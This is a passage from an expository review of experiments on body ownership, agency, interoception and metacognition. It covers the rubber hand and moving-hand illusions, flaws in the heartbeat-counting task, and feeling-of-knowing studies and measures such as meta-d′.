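With a clear view, the illusion should fail once the measured delay passes about 160 ms. With a blurred view, it should survive up to about 260 ms, because a delay of 200 ms could easily be a measurement error. Raising p also makes the brain tolerate longer delays. At p = 0.7, the cut-off with a clear view rises from about 160 to about 210 ms.

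Chancel and colleagues tested the prediction about blurring. Robots stroked the rubber hand and the participant's real hand with varying delays between the strokes, while a headset added visual noise. After each trial, participants said whether the rubber hand had felt like theirs. When the view was noisier, they still felt it was theirs at longer delays. The inference model fitted their answers better than a model in which the brain uses the same cut-off for delay regardless of the noise.

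This is close to Suzuki and colleagues' explanation of binding. In both explanations, the brain draws signals together when it infers that they share a cause. If both are right, ownership and at least one supposed measure of agency depend on the same general kind of inference. The two functions could still be separate, because the inference could use different evidence for each.

### Moving a rubber hand

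Brush strokes can produce ownership, but the participant doesn't move, so the strokes can't show how ownership relates to agency. Kalckert and Ehrsson replaced the strokes with movement. A participant put her right hand into a box and tapped her index finger about once a second. A wooden hand in a glove identical to hers lay on top of the box. A thin rod joined the two index fingers, so the wooden finger rose when she lifted her own.

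In 20 participants, this arrangement produced both ownership (a mean rating of 1.63) and agency (2.44). When the experimenter detached the rod and moved the wooden finger half a second late, ownership fell to −0.99 and agency to 0.66. Kalckert and Ehrsson require a mean of at least 1, so they count both as lost. But 0.66 is still positive, so some people apparently felt some control over a finger that copied their movements late.

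A mismatch in timing between the participant's finger and the wooden one disrupts both agency and ownership, so it can't separate them. In another experiment, with 32 new participants, Kalckert and Ehrsson kept the two fingers moving together but varied who moved them and which way the wooden hand pointed. The participant either tapped her finger herself or relaxed while the experimenter moved both fingers with the rod. The wooden hand either lay in line with her own or was turned by 180 degrees. Passive movement removes the motor command but leaves sight and bodily sensation in agreement. Turning the hand disrupts that agreement, but the participant can still move the wooden finger at will.

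| Condition | Ownership | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Active movement, hand in line | 2.12 | 2.52 |
| Active movement, hand turned | −0.62 | 2.20 |
| Passive movement, hand in line | 1.57 | −0.61 |
| Passive movement, hand turned | −0.91 | −1.50 |

People who moved an artificial hand that was turned out of line with their own gave high ratings for agency and low ratings for ownership. When the artificial hand was in line with their own and the movement was passive, they gave low ratings for agency and high ratings for ownership. Because of this double dissociation, a single resource can't explain both ratings.

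The two functions still affected each other slightly. Agency ratings were higher when the hand was in line, even during passive movement, when participants had sent no motor command. The comparator model does not explain this. The result fits the cue-weighting account, in which a hand that looks like one's own is some evidence that one is moving it. Ownership ratings were also a little higher with active movement when the hand was in line. This difference may not be meaningful, because proprioceptive drift did not differ significantly between active and passive movement in a further experiment.

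Braun, Thorne and colleagues (2014), in *Interplay of Agency and Ownership*, found a similar pattern when an artificial hand pressed a button that produced a tone. Ownership ratings depended mainly on the hand's position and agency ratings on who made the movement, though each factor also affected the other rating. They call this a partial double dissociation. Intentional binding showed only a trend towards being stronger when participants made the movement themselves, and it did not correlate significantly with their agency ratings.

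Kalckert and Ehrsson distinguish agency over one's own body from agency over an outside object, such as a tool or a cursor. A person who moves a rotated wooden hand that doesn't feel like her own has agency over an object. If the two kinds of agency involve different processes, the experiment shows ownership without agency over the body, but not agency over the body without ownership. The latter can hardly occur, because agency over the body here means agency over a hand that feels like one's own. The ratings gave the distinction some preliminary support. Agency was slightly stronger over the hand that felt like the participant's own, and agency and ownership ratings correlated significantly only in that condition.

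### Agency and ownership in the brain

Abdulkarim, Guterstam and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Substrates of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement*, combined all three changes in one experiment. Movement was active or passive, timing was synchronous or out of sync by half a second, and the hand was in line or turned. All 29 participants completed the eight conditions of this 2 × 2 × 2 design, first in a laboratory and then in a brain scanner.

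The ratings reproduced the double dissociation, but more clearly in one direction than the other. Turning the hand had no detectable effect on agency (p = 0.886), but participants felt more ownership of an aligned hand when they moved it themselves than when the experimenter did. Active movement seems to strengthen ownership, although ownership doesn't require it.

Comparing a condition that has agency with one that lacks it would also pick up the brain activity needed to move a finger. Abdulkarim and colleagues avoided this by looking for interactions. For agency, they looked for regions where synchrony raised activity more during active than passive movement. For ownership, they looked for regions where synchrony raised activity more when the hand was in line than when it was turned. These comparisons cancel out the general effects of moving, of synchrony and of seeing a turned hand.

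| What the activity followed | Regions |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Left premotor cortex, left posterior parietal cortex, cerebellum |
| Agency | Left dorsal premotor cortex; right superior temporal cortex, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051) |
| Both, in the same place | Part of the left dorsal premotor cortex |
| Extra activity when both occurred together | Left somatosensory cortex, in the area for the hand |
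| Synchrony, with or without agency | Left insula |
| Asynchrony, with or without agency | Right angular gyrus |

Abdulkarim and colleagues describe the regions for agency and ownership as largely distinct, but their results support this less strongly for agency. Only the premotor region clearly reached significance for agency, and it also responded to ownership. The case for a region specific to agency therefore rests on the superior temporal result, which was less clear. Even a clear result there would not establish specificity unless the region's responses to agency and ownership differed reliably from each other.

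The overlap doesn't show that agency and ownership are one process either. The same small patch of cortex may contain separate groups of neurons, some for locating the hand and others for matching commands to their results. Abdulkarim and colleagues could not tell with this method whether the overlap came from one process or from separate groups of neurons.

They interpret the extra activity in somatosensory cortex as an effect of agency on ownership, because active movement had also raised the ownership ratings. Motor commands might make the sensations from the finger more vivid and so strengthen the feeling that the wooden finger is one's own. Alternatively, they suggest, the activity might reflect agency over one's own body rather than over objects.

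The 2021 taxonomy described earlier lists the angular gyrus under agency. In this experiment, however, the region responded when sight and movement were out of sync, even when the experimenter was moving the finger and the participant had no agency to lose. The activity that earlier studies attributed to loss of agency may instead reflect the detection of a mismatch.

### Suggestion and expectation

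People can often guess what an experimenter hopes to find. In the rubber hand experiment, a participant watches someone stroke a fake hand in time with her own, then reads a statement about whether the fake hand felt like hers. Abdulkarim and colleagues note that the illusion is vivid in only about 60 to 80 per cent of people, and the others may just be less suggestible.

Peter Lush, who also worked on the causal binding study, tested this with colleagues in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand illusion* (2020). They gave 353 people a test of hypnotisability and the rubber hand procedure, and found that more hypnotisable people reported a stronger illusion. They propose that people can, without noticing, produce a real experience to fit what a situation seems to call for, as they do under hypnosis. In *Demand characteristics confound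 the rubber hand illusion* (2020), Lush found that people who only learn about the procedure expect roughly the results that experiments report.

In *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, Ehrsson and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data, measuring the illusion as the difference between synchronous and asynchronous stroking. They found no significant relationship between this difference and hypnotisability. More hypnotisable people gave higher ratings overall, including in conditions that should not produce the illusion. Lush and Anil Seth replied that asynchronous stroking doesn't control for expectation, because participants expect to feel less when the brushes are out of sync.

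The reply's logic is correct, since subtracting one condition from another can't remove an expectation that applies to only one of them. But the argument also requires expectations to be strong enough to produce the difference. Mel Slater and Ehrsson examined this in *Multisensory integration dominates hypnotisability and expectations in the rubber hand illusion* (2022), again using the data from the 353 participants. Synchronous stroking produced higher ratings and more drift at every level of hypnotisability, and participants' stated expectations made very little difference. Suggestion probably strengthens the reports, but on this evidence it is unlikely to account for most of the illusion. Some doubt remains because people may form expectations during the session that they didn't have when asked beforehand.

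Other results are open to both readings. Berger and colleagues report that people, at least those susceptible to the moving-hand illusion, can experience it by only imagining that they move their finger in time with a robotic one. They take this to mean that an imagined sensation can combine with a real one. A sceptic could answer that hypnotists also ask people to imagine sensations, so the effect might come from suggestion. The experiment with visual noise has a similar weakness. Blurring makes a delay harder to notice, so a participant who said "mine" whenever the strokes looked simultaneous could have shown much the same pattern.

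The objection may apply more strongly to the moving-hand experiment than to the one with brushes. Most people already believe that they can control something that isn't part of them, such as a car, and that an arm is still theirs when a doctor lifts it. Someone who felt no illusion and answered the questionnaire from these beliefs would give roughly the ratings that Kalckert and Ehrsson found. In the later study, all 29 participants had answered questions about ownership and agency in every condition before they entered the scanner. Control statements can help identify participants who agree with everything, but not those who have worked out which statements should go with which condition.

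If participants were only reporting what seemed appropriate, the moving-hand experiments would show that people have separate concepts of agency and ownership, but not whether they experience the two separately. The brain results would not settle this, since thinking about the two concepts could also produce different patterns of activity. The other measures currently offer little independent support, because proprioceptive drift tracks ownership imperfectly and intentional binding may reflect causation in general rather than agency.

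In Lush's own version of the objection, participants really do feel that a passively moved hand is theirs and that they are not moving it, but suggestion produces these feelings. Participants would then still experience ownership without agency, but the explanation of this dissociation based on matching signals from the senses and motor commands would fail.

Neither version would show that agency and ownership are the same function. People experience ownership without agency whenever someone else lifts their arm, so demonstrating it doesn't require an illusion. The case for agency without ownership depends more on the experiments, because controlling a car or a cursor is agency over an object, not a body part. Better evidence would come from people who disown a real limb they can still move at will.

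## Experiments on sensing the inside of the body

Researchers can easily stroke a participant's hand or move her finger, but they cannot easily stimulate her heart. In most experiments on interoception, they therefore wait for the body to produce a signal and ask participants whether they noticed it. They usually use the heartbeat, because it is easy to record and people cannot directly control it. The experiments test how well people sense their own bodies and whether signals from inside help to make a body feel like one's own.

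### From the organs to the insula

Nerves carry signals from the heart, lungs and gut to the brainstem and other regions below the cortex, where they drive reflexes that keep the body stable. If the woman in the kitchen stands up quickly and her blood pressure drops, a reflex speeds up her heart whether or not she notices. The signals also reach the insula, a fold of cortex on each side of the brain. According to Mograbi and colleagues, the insula combines them with information from the other senses, and its front part supports conscious feelings, such as the feeling of a pounding heart.

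*The multisensory basis of the self* (Tsakiris, 2016) cites some evidence for the insula's role. In a brain-imaging study, people with more activity in the right anterior insula were better at detecting their heartbeats. A patient also became less aware of their heartbeat after surgery on the insula. Heartbeats may also reach awareness through the nerves that serve touch, because the heart knocks against the chest wall and the pulse presses on the skin. *Human self and Neurosurgery* (Al Awadhi, Kiss-Bodolay and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with two pathways, one through these nerves and one through the insula and anterior cingulate.

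Mograbi and colleagues favour the view that the brain predicts signals from the body and responds when the actual signals differ. Suppose a woman's brain predicts a heart rate of 70 beats a minute and the signals indicate 90. Her brain can change the prediction, in which case she may notice that her heart is racing, or it can slow her heart towards 70. The brain can also prepare for what is coming. If she is about to run for a bus, it predicts a faster heartbeat and speeds up her heart before her muscles need the extra blood.

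This theory resembles the comparator model of agency, and its predictions may also come from a copy of the brain's commands, in this case those sent to the organs. However, a mismatch leads to a new perception or a bodily adjustment, not to a loss of agency. Mograbi and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this kind of theory is still emerging. Almost any result will fit it unless its supporters say in advance when the brain will revise a prediction and when it will regulate the body instead.

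### Accuracy, self-report and insight

In *Knowing your own heart*, Garfinkel, Seth and colleagues (2015) divided interoception into three parts. Accuracy is how well someone detects bodily signals in an objective test. Self-reported sensitivity is how good they think they are at detecting them, or how much they say they attend to their body. Insight is how closely their confidence follows their accuracy, which makes it a kind of metacognition. A man who feels sure that he notices every heartbeat but is wrong about most of them has high self-reported sensitivity, low accuracy and poor insight.

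Garfinkel and colleagues gave 80 people two tasks. In heartbeat counting, participants silently counted their heartbeats over six intervals of 25 to 50 seconds. In heartbeat discrimination, they heard 15 sets of ten tones and judged whether each set was in time with their heart. The tones came 250 ms after each heartbeat in the synchronous sets and 550 ms after it in the others. Participants also rated their confidence in their answers.

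In *The relationship between heartbeat counting and heartbeat discrimination*, Hickman, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2020) pooled the correlations from this and other studies to check whether the two tasks measure the same ability.

| Measure compared across the two tasks | Correlation in Garfinkel and colleagues | Pooled correlation | Studies pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.32 | 0.21 | 22 |
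| Confidence | 0.71 | 0.60 | 7 |
| Insight | 0.10 | 0.09 | 6 |

People who were confident on one task tended to be confident on the other, but accuracy on one only weakly predicted accuracy on the other. The tasks shared 36 per cent of the variation in confidence but only 4.4 per cent of the variation in accuracy (the squares of the pooled correlations). People seem to have a fairly stable opinion of their own sensitivity across tasks, however well they perform.

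The result for insight is harder to interpret. In the counting task, researchers usually calculate insight by correlating a person's confidence with their accuracy over three to six trials. With so few trials, the correlation is unreliable enough that the figure could be close to 0.09 even if insight into one's heartbeat were a single ability.

Self-report also seems to cover at least two things. Murphy, Catmur and Bird (2019), in *Classifying individual differences in interoception*, point out that people giving confidence ratings judge how accurate they are, while people answering a popular questionnaire report how often they notice their body. Scores on the two usually don't correlate. Someone who worries about her heart, for example, may attend to it all day and still misjudge how fast it is beating. Murphy and colleagues therefore separate accuracy from attention and, within each, measured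 performance from self-report. Mixing up these measures can change a study's conclusion. Researchers found an unusual pattern in autistic people when they compared accuracy with answers to the attention questionnaire, but not when they compared accuracy with confidence.

### What the counting task measures

All of this depends on measuring accuracy properly, and the most common test has a serious weakness. For each interval in the counting task, the usual score is:

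score = 1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| / recorded beats

The final score is the average over the intervals, and a perfect count gives 1. The table applies the formula to a 30-second interval.

| Participant | Recorded beats | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels and counts four beats in five | 35 | 28 | 0.80 |
| Feels nothing and counts seconds | 35 | 30 | 0.86 |
| Feels nothing and counts seconds, with a slower heart | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
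| Feels nothing and counts seconds, with a faster heart | 45 | 30 | 0.67 |

In a heartbeat-counting task, someone who feels no heartbeats and counts seconds instead can score higher than someone who feels most of her heartbeats. His score also depends on how fast his heart is beating, although he senses it equally badly at every speed.

Zamariola, Maurage and colleagues found the same problem in scores from 572 students in their 2018 study, *Interoceptive Accuracy Scores from the Heartbeat Counting Task are Problematic*. More than 95 per cent of the students reported too few beats, so the score mostly reflected how many beats they failed to report. Students with slower hearts tended to score higher (r = −0.36). The number of beats reported was only weakly related to the number that occurred (r = 0.16).

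That last correlation could be low even if everyone were counting real sensations, because one person might feel half of her heartbeats and another nearly all of his. A better test is to change one person's heart rate and see whether the count changes too. Zamariola and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment that did this with patients who had pacemakers. When the researchers set the patients' hearts to 50, 75 or 110 beats a minute, the number of beats they reported did not change, apparently because they were reporting what they believed about their hearts.

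Scores on the heartbeat counting task also depend on the instructions, which originally let people estimate. When Desmedt, Luminet and Corneille (2018), in *The Heartbeat Counting Task Largely Involves non-Interoceptive Processes*, told participants to report only the beats they felt, scores fell by about half. Some of that fall may have come from people leaving out faint beats because they were told not to guess. But Desmedt, Corneille and colleagues (2020), in *Contribution of time estimation and knowledge to heartbeat counting task performance*, found that under the original instructions people drew on their sense of time and their knowledge of heart rates. In *Increasing familiarity with the heartbeat counting task*, people who scored higher at counting heartbeats tended to score higher on a visual counting task (a correlation of 0.27), which may reflect a general habit of counting when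 unsure.

The predictive account complicates this criticism because, if perception of the body consists partly of expectation, a participant who reports the heart rate she expects may really feel those beats. Her report would still be inaccurate, and the score would be a poor measure of what her heart is doing.

### Tasks that make guessing harder

The discrimination task avoids the problem, because knowing one's heart rate doesn't help in judging whether tones are in time with one's heartbeats. But the experimenter has to assume when people feel each beat, and this varies. Someone who feels her heartbeat late might correctly match it to tones that count as out of time, and so score badly. According to Desmedt, Luminet and colleagues, in *The New Measures of Interoceptive Accuracy*, usually only about one person in four is classified as able to detect their heartbeat. Offering tones at six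 different delays removes the need for the assumption, but this version takes a long time and only about 30 per cent of people perform above chance.

The newer phase adjustment task lets participants set the delay between heartbeat and tone themselves. They hear tones at the rate of their own heart and turn a dial until the tones seem to coincide with their heartbeats. The score measures how consistent their settings are across trials, from 0 for random settings to 1 for identical ones, so someone who always feels their pulse late can still score well.

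*The Electrocardiogram‐Based Phase Adjustment Task (PAT‐ECG)* (Hodgetts, Gallicchio and colleagues, September 2026) describes a version of the phase adjustment task that times the heartbeat using electrodes. Earlier versions used a phone camera pressed against the finger, which might make the pulse easier to feel there. Of 91 participants, 17 per cent met the criterion for sensing their heartbeat at rest. That figure may depend on the criterion, since Hodgetts and colleagues compared eight. The task also requires people to judge whether a sound and a sensation occur together, so someone who feels their heartbeat but judges this poorly will fail.

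Most people who fail these tests at rest can presumably feel their hearts pound after climbing stairs, so low pass rates don't mean that most people lack interoception. Some tests therefore change how the heart beats. In one, participants receive infusions of either salt water or isoproterenol, a drug that stimulates the heart, without knowing which. They turn a dial to show how strong the sensations are, and the score is the correlation between the dial and their heart rate. Guessing helps little, but a doctor must be present and the drug affects more than the heart. Desmedt and colleagues consider a cheaper alternative promising. It keeps the counting task but scores whether a person's reports rise and fall with changes in her own heart rate.

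Tests of other organs have their own difficulties. In some, participants breathe through a tube and say when the experimenter has added resistance. This is often unpleasant, so it is hard to separate sensing the breath from feeling distressed. Inflating a small balloon in the oesophagus or colon gives good control over the signal but is invasive. Drinking water until full is easier on the participant but gives less control. Murphy and colleagues note that a person could be very good at sensing her heart and bad at sensing her breath or stomach. If so, interoception may be several functions, and a heartbeat score is a poor measure of how well someone senses other organs.

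### Bodies that flash in time with the heart

In 2013 two groups adapted the rubber hand illusion, replacing touch with the heartbeat. Suzuki, Garfinkel and colleagues showed participants a virtual image of their own hand that pulsed in or out of time with their heart. According to Tsakiris, participants felt that the virtual hand was theirs when it pulsed in time but not out of time.

Aspell, Heydrich and colleagues studied the whole body in *Turning Body and Self Inside Out*. Participants saw a video image of their own body in front of them, with a flashing, glowing outline. When the flashes matched their heartbeats, participants identified more with the image and felt physically closer to it, although nobody had told them that the flashes showed their heartbeats. They also tended to feel touches on their backs as nearer to the image than the touches really were.

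This secrecy helps with the problem of expectation described earlier. Participants can see whether two brushes move together, but most people can't tell whether a flash matches their heartbeat, so they would struggle to work out which condition should produce the illusion. The secrecy helps less with Suzuki's result, because the participants with higher heartbeat accuracy experienced a stronger illusion and were also the most likely to notice the match.

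The whole-body effect has some further support from two studies, cited by Al Awadhi and colleagues, in which flashes in time with the heart strengthened people's identification with a virtual body. However, Al Awadhi's team includes Olaf Blanke, who helped to develop the full-body illusion and co-authored Aspell's study, so a repeat by an unconnected laboratory would be more convincing. In Tsakiris's review, the result for the hand comes from one experiment.

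By contrast, when people saw an image of their torso flash in time with their breath, they felt located closer to the image but did not report a sense of owning it. Slow, gentle stroking of the skin strengthens the ordinary rubber hand illusion. Some researchers count this kind of touch as interoceptive because of the nerve fibres it activates.

Tsakiris and colleagues had earlier found that people who were less accurate at sensing their heartbeat experienced a stronger rubber hand illusion, the opposite of Suzuki's pattern. Tsakiris explains that in the brush version, inner signals anchor people to their real hand, while in the heartbeat version the same signals appear on the hand they see. This is plausible, but he proposed it after both results were known. A later study of children also found the link with the brush version, but Horváth and colleagues did not find it in *Proprioception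 but not cardiac interoception is related to the rubber hand illusion* (2020).

Ownership might also affect the regulation of the body. In one well-known experiment, participants' real hands cooled slightly when the rubber hand felt like their own, as if the brain no longer fully treated the real hand as part of the body. De Haan and colleagues (2017) tried to reproduce this in several experiments and found no consistent cooling.

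The flashing experiments suggest that the heartbeat can contribute to body ownership, as touch and movement do. It can't be necessary for ownership of a fake hand, since brush strokes produce the illusion without any display of the heartbeat. The experiments also don't show whether interoception can change while ownership stays the same. Isoproterenol could be used to test this. If the drug made people feel their hearts much more strongly without altering the illusion, that would be evidence that interoception is a separate function.

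### Brain responses to heartbeats

Researchers can also study how the brain registers heartbeats without asking anyone to feel them. They record brain activity over many beats, line up the recordings by the peak of each beat, and average them. Activity unrelated to the heart mostly cancels out, leaving the heartbeat-evoked response. Participants can't produce this response by guessing, but the heart's electrical field also reaches the sensors, so researchers have to rule it out as the source.

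In *Neural responses to heartbeats in the default network encode the self in spontaneous thoughts*, Babo-Rebelo, Richter and Tallon-Baudry (2016) let participants' minds wander and interrupted them at random. Participants then rated how far they had been the one acting or perceiving in the thought, and how far they had been thinking about themselves. Planning to phone a friend would score high on the first scale, and wondering whether one is too impatient would score high on the second. Ratings on the first scale varied with the brain's response to heartbeats in the ventral precuneus, and ratings on the second varied with the response in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Heart rate, breathing and pupil size did not vary with the ratings, so the result can't simply be due to exciting thoughts speeding up the heart.

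Another 2016 study, by Park and colleagues, found that heartbeat-evoked responses also changed with how strongly people identified with a virtual body during the full-body illusion. Al Awadhi and colleagues propose monitoring these responses during brain surgery to help protect the patient's sense of self.

That proposal needs stronger evidence than a correlation. Brain regions that are active during thoughts about oneself may respond differently to any incoming signal, including the heartbeat. Playing faint, irrelevant sounds during the same thoughts would test this. If the link with the heart is special, responses to the sounds should not change in the same way. Even a special link would be at the implicit level, since participants in these experiments don't have to feel their heartbeats.

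## Experiments on knowing what one knows

Researchers measure people's insight into their own heartbeat by comparing their confidence with a recording of their hearts. Since the 1960s, memory researchers have similarly compared how sure people are that they know something with how well they do when tested on it.

### The feeling of knowing

Someone who can't name the capital of Finland may still be sure that she knows it. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested how accurate such feelings are. As Koriat (1995) describes the procedure in *Our Knowledge of Our Own Knowledge*, participants answered general-knowledge questions. When they could not recall an answer, they judged whether they knew it well enough to recognise it, then tried to pick it out from several options. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, these judgements predicted fairly accurately which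 answers people would and would not recognise. Many later studies found the same, though the correlations are generally not very high.

Telling participants that an answer is wrong can help them judge whether they would recognise the right one. Suppose a participant hesitates between San Francisco and Sacramento as the capital of California and says San Francisco. If the experimenter tells her that she is wrong, she can be almost certain that she would recognise the right answer. Some of the accuracy in these studies may therefore come from this feedback, though it can't explain accurate judgements about questions that participants left blank.

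Hart proposed that the mind has a monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory before the search begins. Koriat compares this monitor to the directory on a computer disk, which lists the files, so the computer can detect that one is missing without searching the whole disk. Such a monitor would save people from useless searching and explain why the feeling of knowing is accurate, but it would not explain why people sometimes feel sure of answers they never learned.

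On the rival account, people cannot inspect their memories directly. They infer that they know an answer from clues, such as how familiar the question seems or how much comes to mind when they try to answer it. This account resembles the cue-weighting account of agency and similarly predicts that misleading clues should produce false feelings of knowing.

### Familiar questions

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, used arithmetic to test whether people can tell that they know an answer before they retrieve it. Participants repeatedly saw problems such as 23 × 27 and gradually learned some of the answers by heart. Each time a problem appeared, they had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. They then had 1.4 seconds to start giving a retrieved answer, or 20 seconds if they had chosen to calculate. They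 usually chose correctly, although the first deadline was meant to make them choose before any answer came to mind.

The researchers then switched the operation in some familiar problems, for example from multiplication to addition. Participants were just as likely to think they knew the answers to these new problems as to the old ones. How often participants had seen the parts of a problem predicted their choices better than whether they knew its answer.

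Participants may have missed the change of sign and glimpsed the answer to the old problem. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997) tried to rule this out with 25 participants in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*. For some problems, the screen went blank on five of every seven presentations, as soon as the person had chosen between retrieving and calculating. Participants therefore became familiar with these problems but had little practice answering them. If people chose by glimpsing an answer, they should rarely have chosen retrieval for these problems. Schunn and colleagues found that the choice depended on how familiar the problem was and not on whether participants could retrieve an answer, even when they had become familiar with the problems a day earlier.

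Schwartz and Metcalfe's *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* found a similar split between the feeling of knowing and recall, using pairs of words. Showing people the first word of a pair beforehand strengthened their feeling that they knew the second, but did not help them recall it. Having them generate the second word while learning the pair, instead of just reading it, improved recall without strengthening the feeling. The evidence was less clear in a third experiment with general-knowledge questions, where showing people the answers also strengthened the feeling.

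### Fragments of an answer

Familiarity can't be the only clue, because people often search for an answer before judging whether they know it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, proposed that they then rely on how much comes to mind, whether or not it is correct. In the 1995 paper, he describes trying to remember the author of a book on thinking while the letters W, N and S kept coming to him. A friend suggested Wason, which was wrong. Once he put those letters aside, he soon remembered the right name, McKellar. Hart's account would attribute his feeling of knowing to the stored name McKellar, whereas Koriat's attributes it partly to the letters from Wason.

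To test the proposal, Koriat gave 30 students 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR. They saw each string for one second, named the colours of words for 18 seconds, and then reported any letters they remembered. They earned a point for each correct letter but nothing if they reported a wrong one, so they had a reason not to guess. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to recognise the string, and tried to pick it out from eight strings.

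The table shows how the number of letters of each kind correlated with the feeling of knowing and with recognition, with the number of the other kind held constant.

| Letters reported | Correlation with feeling of knowing | Correlation with recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Wrong | 0.76 | −0.52 |

People felt more sure that they would recognise a string when they recalled more letters, even wrong ones, although wrong letters made them less likely to succeed. On two trials, students reported four wrong letters that were the entire previous string, and their average rating was 90. The correlations in the table come from averages across people and trials, so they overstate how well letters predict any single judgement.

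The feeling of knowing was still useful overall, because about 89 per cent of the letters that people reported were correct. On this account, a person's feeling of knowing is accurate because what comes to mind is usually right, so she doesn't need a separate monitor. Koriat also found that the number of letters predicted recognition (0.58) about as well as the students' own ratings did (0.55). He concludes that the ratings draw only on what people retrieve. The similar correlations don't establish this, because two predictors can be equally good for different reasons. A stronger test would check whether ratings still predicted recognition among trials on which people reported the same number of letters.

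If accurate confidence depends on reliable clues, people's confidence should be inaccurate when the clues mislead. Koriat asked 100 English speakers to match pairs of opposites in languages they didn't know with their English translations, such as deciding which of the Chinese words *ching* and *chung* means "light" and which means "heavy". He deliberately included many pairs for which most people prefer the wrong match. When most people favoured the right match, those who gave the highest confidence rating were correct 85 per cent of the time. When most favoured the wrong match, people were more likely to be wrong the more confident they were. This is good evidence that confidence can depend on how compelling an answer seems, but it doesn't refute Hart, because people had no stored translations for a monitor to detect.

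The two kinds of clue probably work at different times. In *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) propose that familiarity acts first. What comes to mind matters later, and only if the question seemed familiar enough to be worth a search. When the woman in the kitchen hears the actor on the radio, his familiar voice prompts her to search for his name. The films and first letters that then come to mind strengthen her feeling that she knows it.

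### Sensitivity and overconfidence

Researchers comparing people need to separate how confident someone is from how well that confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. Two people who each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and say after each answer whether they are confident, can differ in both respects.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Confident when right | 60 of 70 (86%) | 50 of 70 (71%) |
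| Confident when wrong | 5 of 30 (17%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Confident overall | 65 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| Right when confident | 60 of 65 (92%) | 50 of 71 (70%) |

The second person is confident on 71 answers and gets 70 right, so overall he is almost perfectly calibrated, while the first is slightly underconfident. But a friend deciding which answers to trust would learn a great deal from the first person's confidence and almost nothing from the second's. This is because the first person has high metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the second has almost none. If the second person became confident about everything, he would be badly overconfident, but his sensitivity would hardly change.

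Sensitivity also depends on how hard the task is, because people can usually tell right answers from wrong ones more easily when they do well. In 2012 Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a measure that takes this into account, called meta-d′. It comes from signal detection theory, which treats each judgement as a reading on a noisy scale. For example, a person sees two circles and has to say which contains more dots. Readings above zero favour the right-hand circle and readings below zero the left. When the right-hand circle really has more dots, her readings form a bell curve centred above zero, and when the left one has more, they form a curve centred below it. The distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations, is d′ ("d prime"). For someone with no bias towards either side, it is:

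d′ = 2 × z(proportion correct)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. If she is right 70 per cent of the time, z is 0.52 and d′ is about 1.05. An ideal rater would be more confident the further a reading fell from zero, so d′ determines how well her confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal rater would need to produce the confidence ratings she gave. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives her metacognitive efficiency. A value of 1 means that her confidence is as informative as an ideal rater's would be, given how well she did the task, and a value of 0.5 means that it is half as informative.

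The two people above show a weakness of the measure. If each question offered two options, the second person's meta-d′ and efficiency would both be about 0.08. The first person's meta-d′ would be about 3.3 and her efficiency about 3.1, roughly three times the ideal. According to the theory, an ideal rater who was confident on 60 of her 70 right answers would also be confident on about 21 of her 30 wrong ones, because noise sometimes produces a strong reading in favour of the wrong option. This assumption is reasonable for judgements about dots but less so for general knowledge. A person might know 40 answers and guess the other 60, getting about 30 of those right by luck. She would also score about 70, but she could be confident on exactly the 40 she knew.

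In 2025 Dobromir Rahnev compared 17 measures of metacognition and found that many still depended strongly on task performance. Most gave consistent results within a session, but a person's results agreed poorly between sessions. With few trials, an estimate of meta-d′ can be negative, which makes no sense as an amount of ability.

### One ability or several

Knowing one's limits may be a single ability applied to many subjects. If so, people who know when they have misjudged the number of dots should also tend to know when they have misremembered a word. In 2018 Marion Rouault and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found that people with good insight into one sense, such as sight, tended to have good insight into another. Insight into perception did not correlate with insight into memory, but they warned that the studies may have been too small to detect a correlation. Two years later,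 Audrey Mazancieux and colleagues gave 181 people similar tests of perception, memory for events, general knowledge and reasoning that requires control of attention. Metacognitive efficiency correlated positively across the tasks, and they argued that people have a partly general ability.

The larger study is better evidence, particularly because unreliable tests make correlations look weaker than they are. A near-zero correlation in a small study can therefore occur even when there is a good deal of overlap.

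Brain imaging suggests a similar mixture. According to Kandilas and colleagues, judging one's own performance engages a common network across different tasks, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and the insula. *Thinking about thinking*, a meta-analysis of imaging studies, also describes regions whose involvement depends on what the person is judging. A shared region could support a shared ability, or just something that every such task requires, such as using a rating scale.

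### Patients with prefrontal damage

Brain damage can show whether people can lose insight into one ability while keeping it for another. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, tested 7 people who had had surgery at the front of the prefrontal cortex, 11 who had had it on the temporal lobe, and 19 healthy people. In 200 trials, participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and chose the one with more. The computer adjusted the difference in dots so that everyone chose correctly about 65 per cent of the time. In another 200 trials, participants chose which of two words had been on a list they had studied. They rated their confidence after every choice in both tasks.

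The groups differed in metacognitive efficiency, but not significantly in how many answers they got right or in their average confidence.

| Group | Efficiency for dots | Efficiency for words |
|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal surgery | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal surgery | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Healthy | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The prefrontal patients were poor at telling when they had misjudged the dots, but about as good as the other groups at telling when they had picked the wrong word. The difference between them and the healthy group was significantly larger for dots than for words (p = 0.010), so the result doesn't depend on one score falling just below a cut-off. The evidence that they did worse than the temporal patients was weaker, with p-values of 0.059 and 0.044 on two tests.

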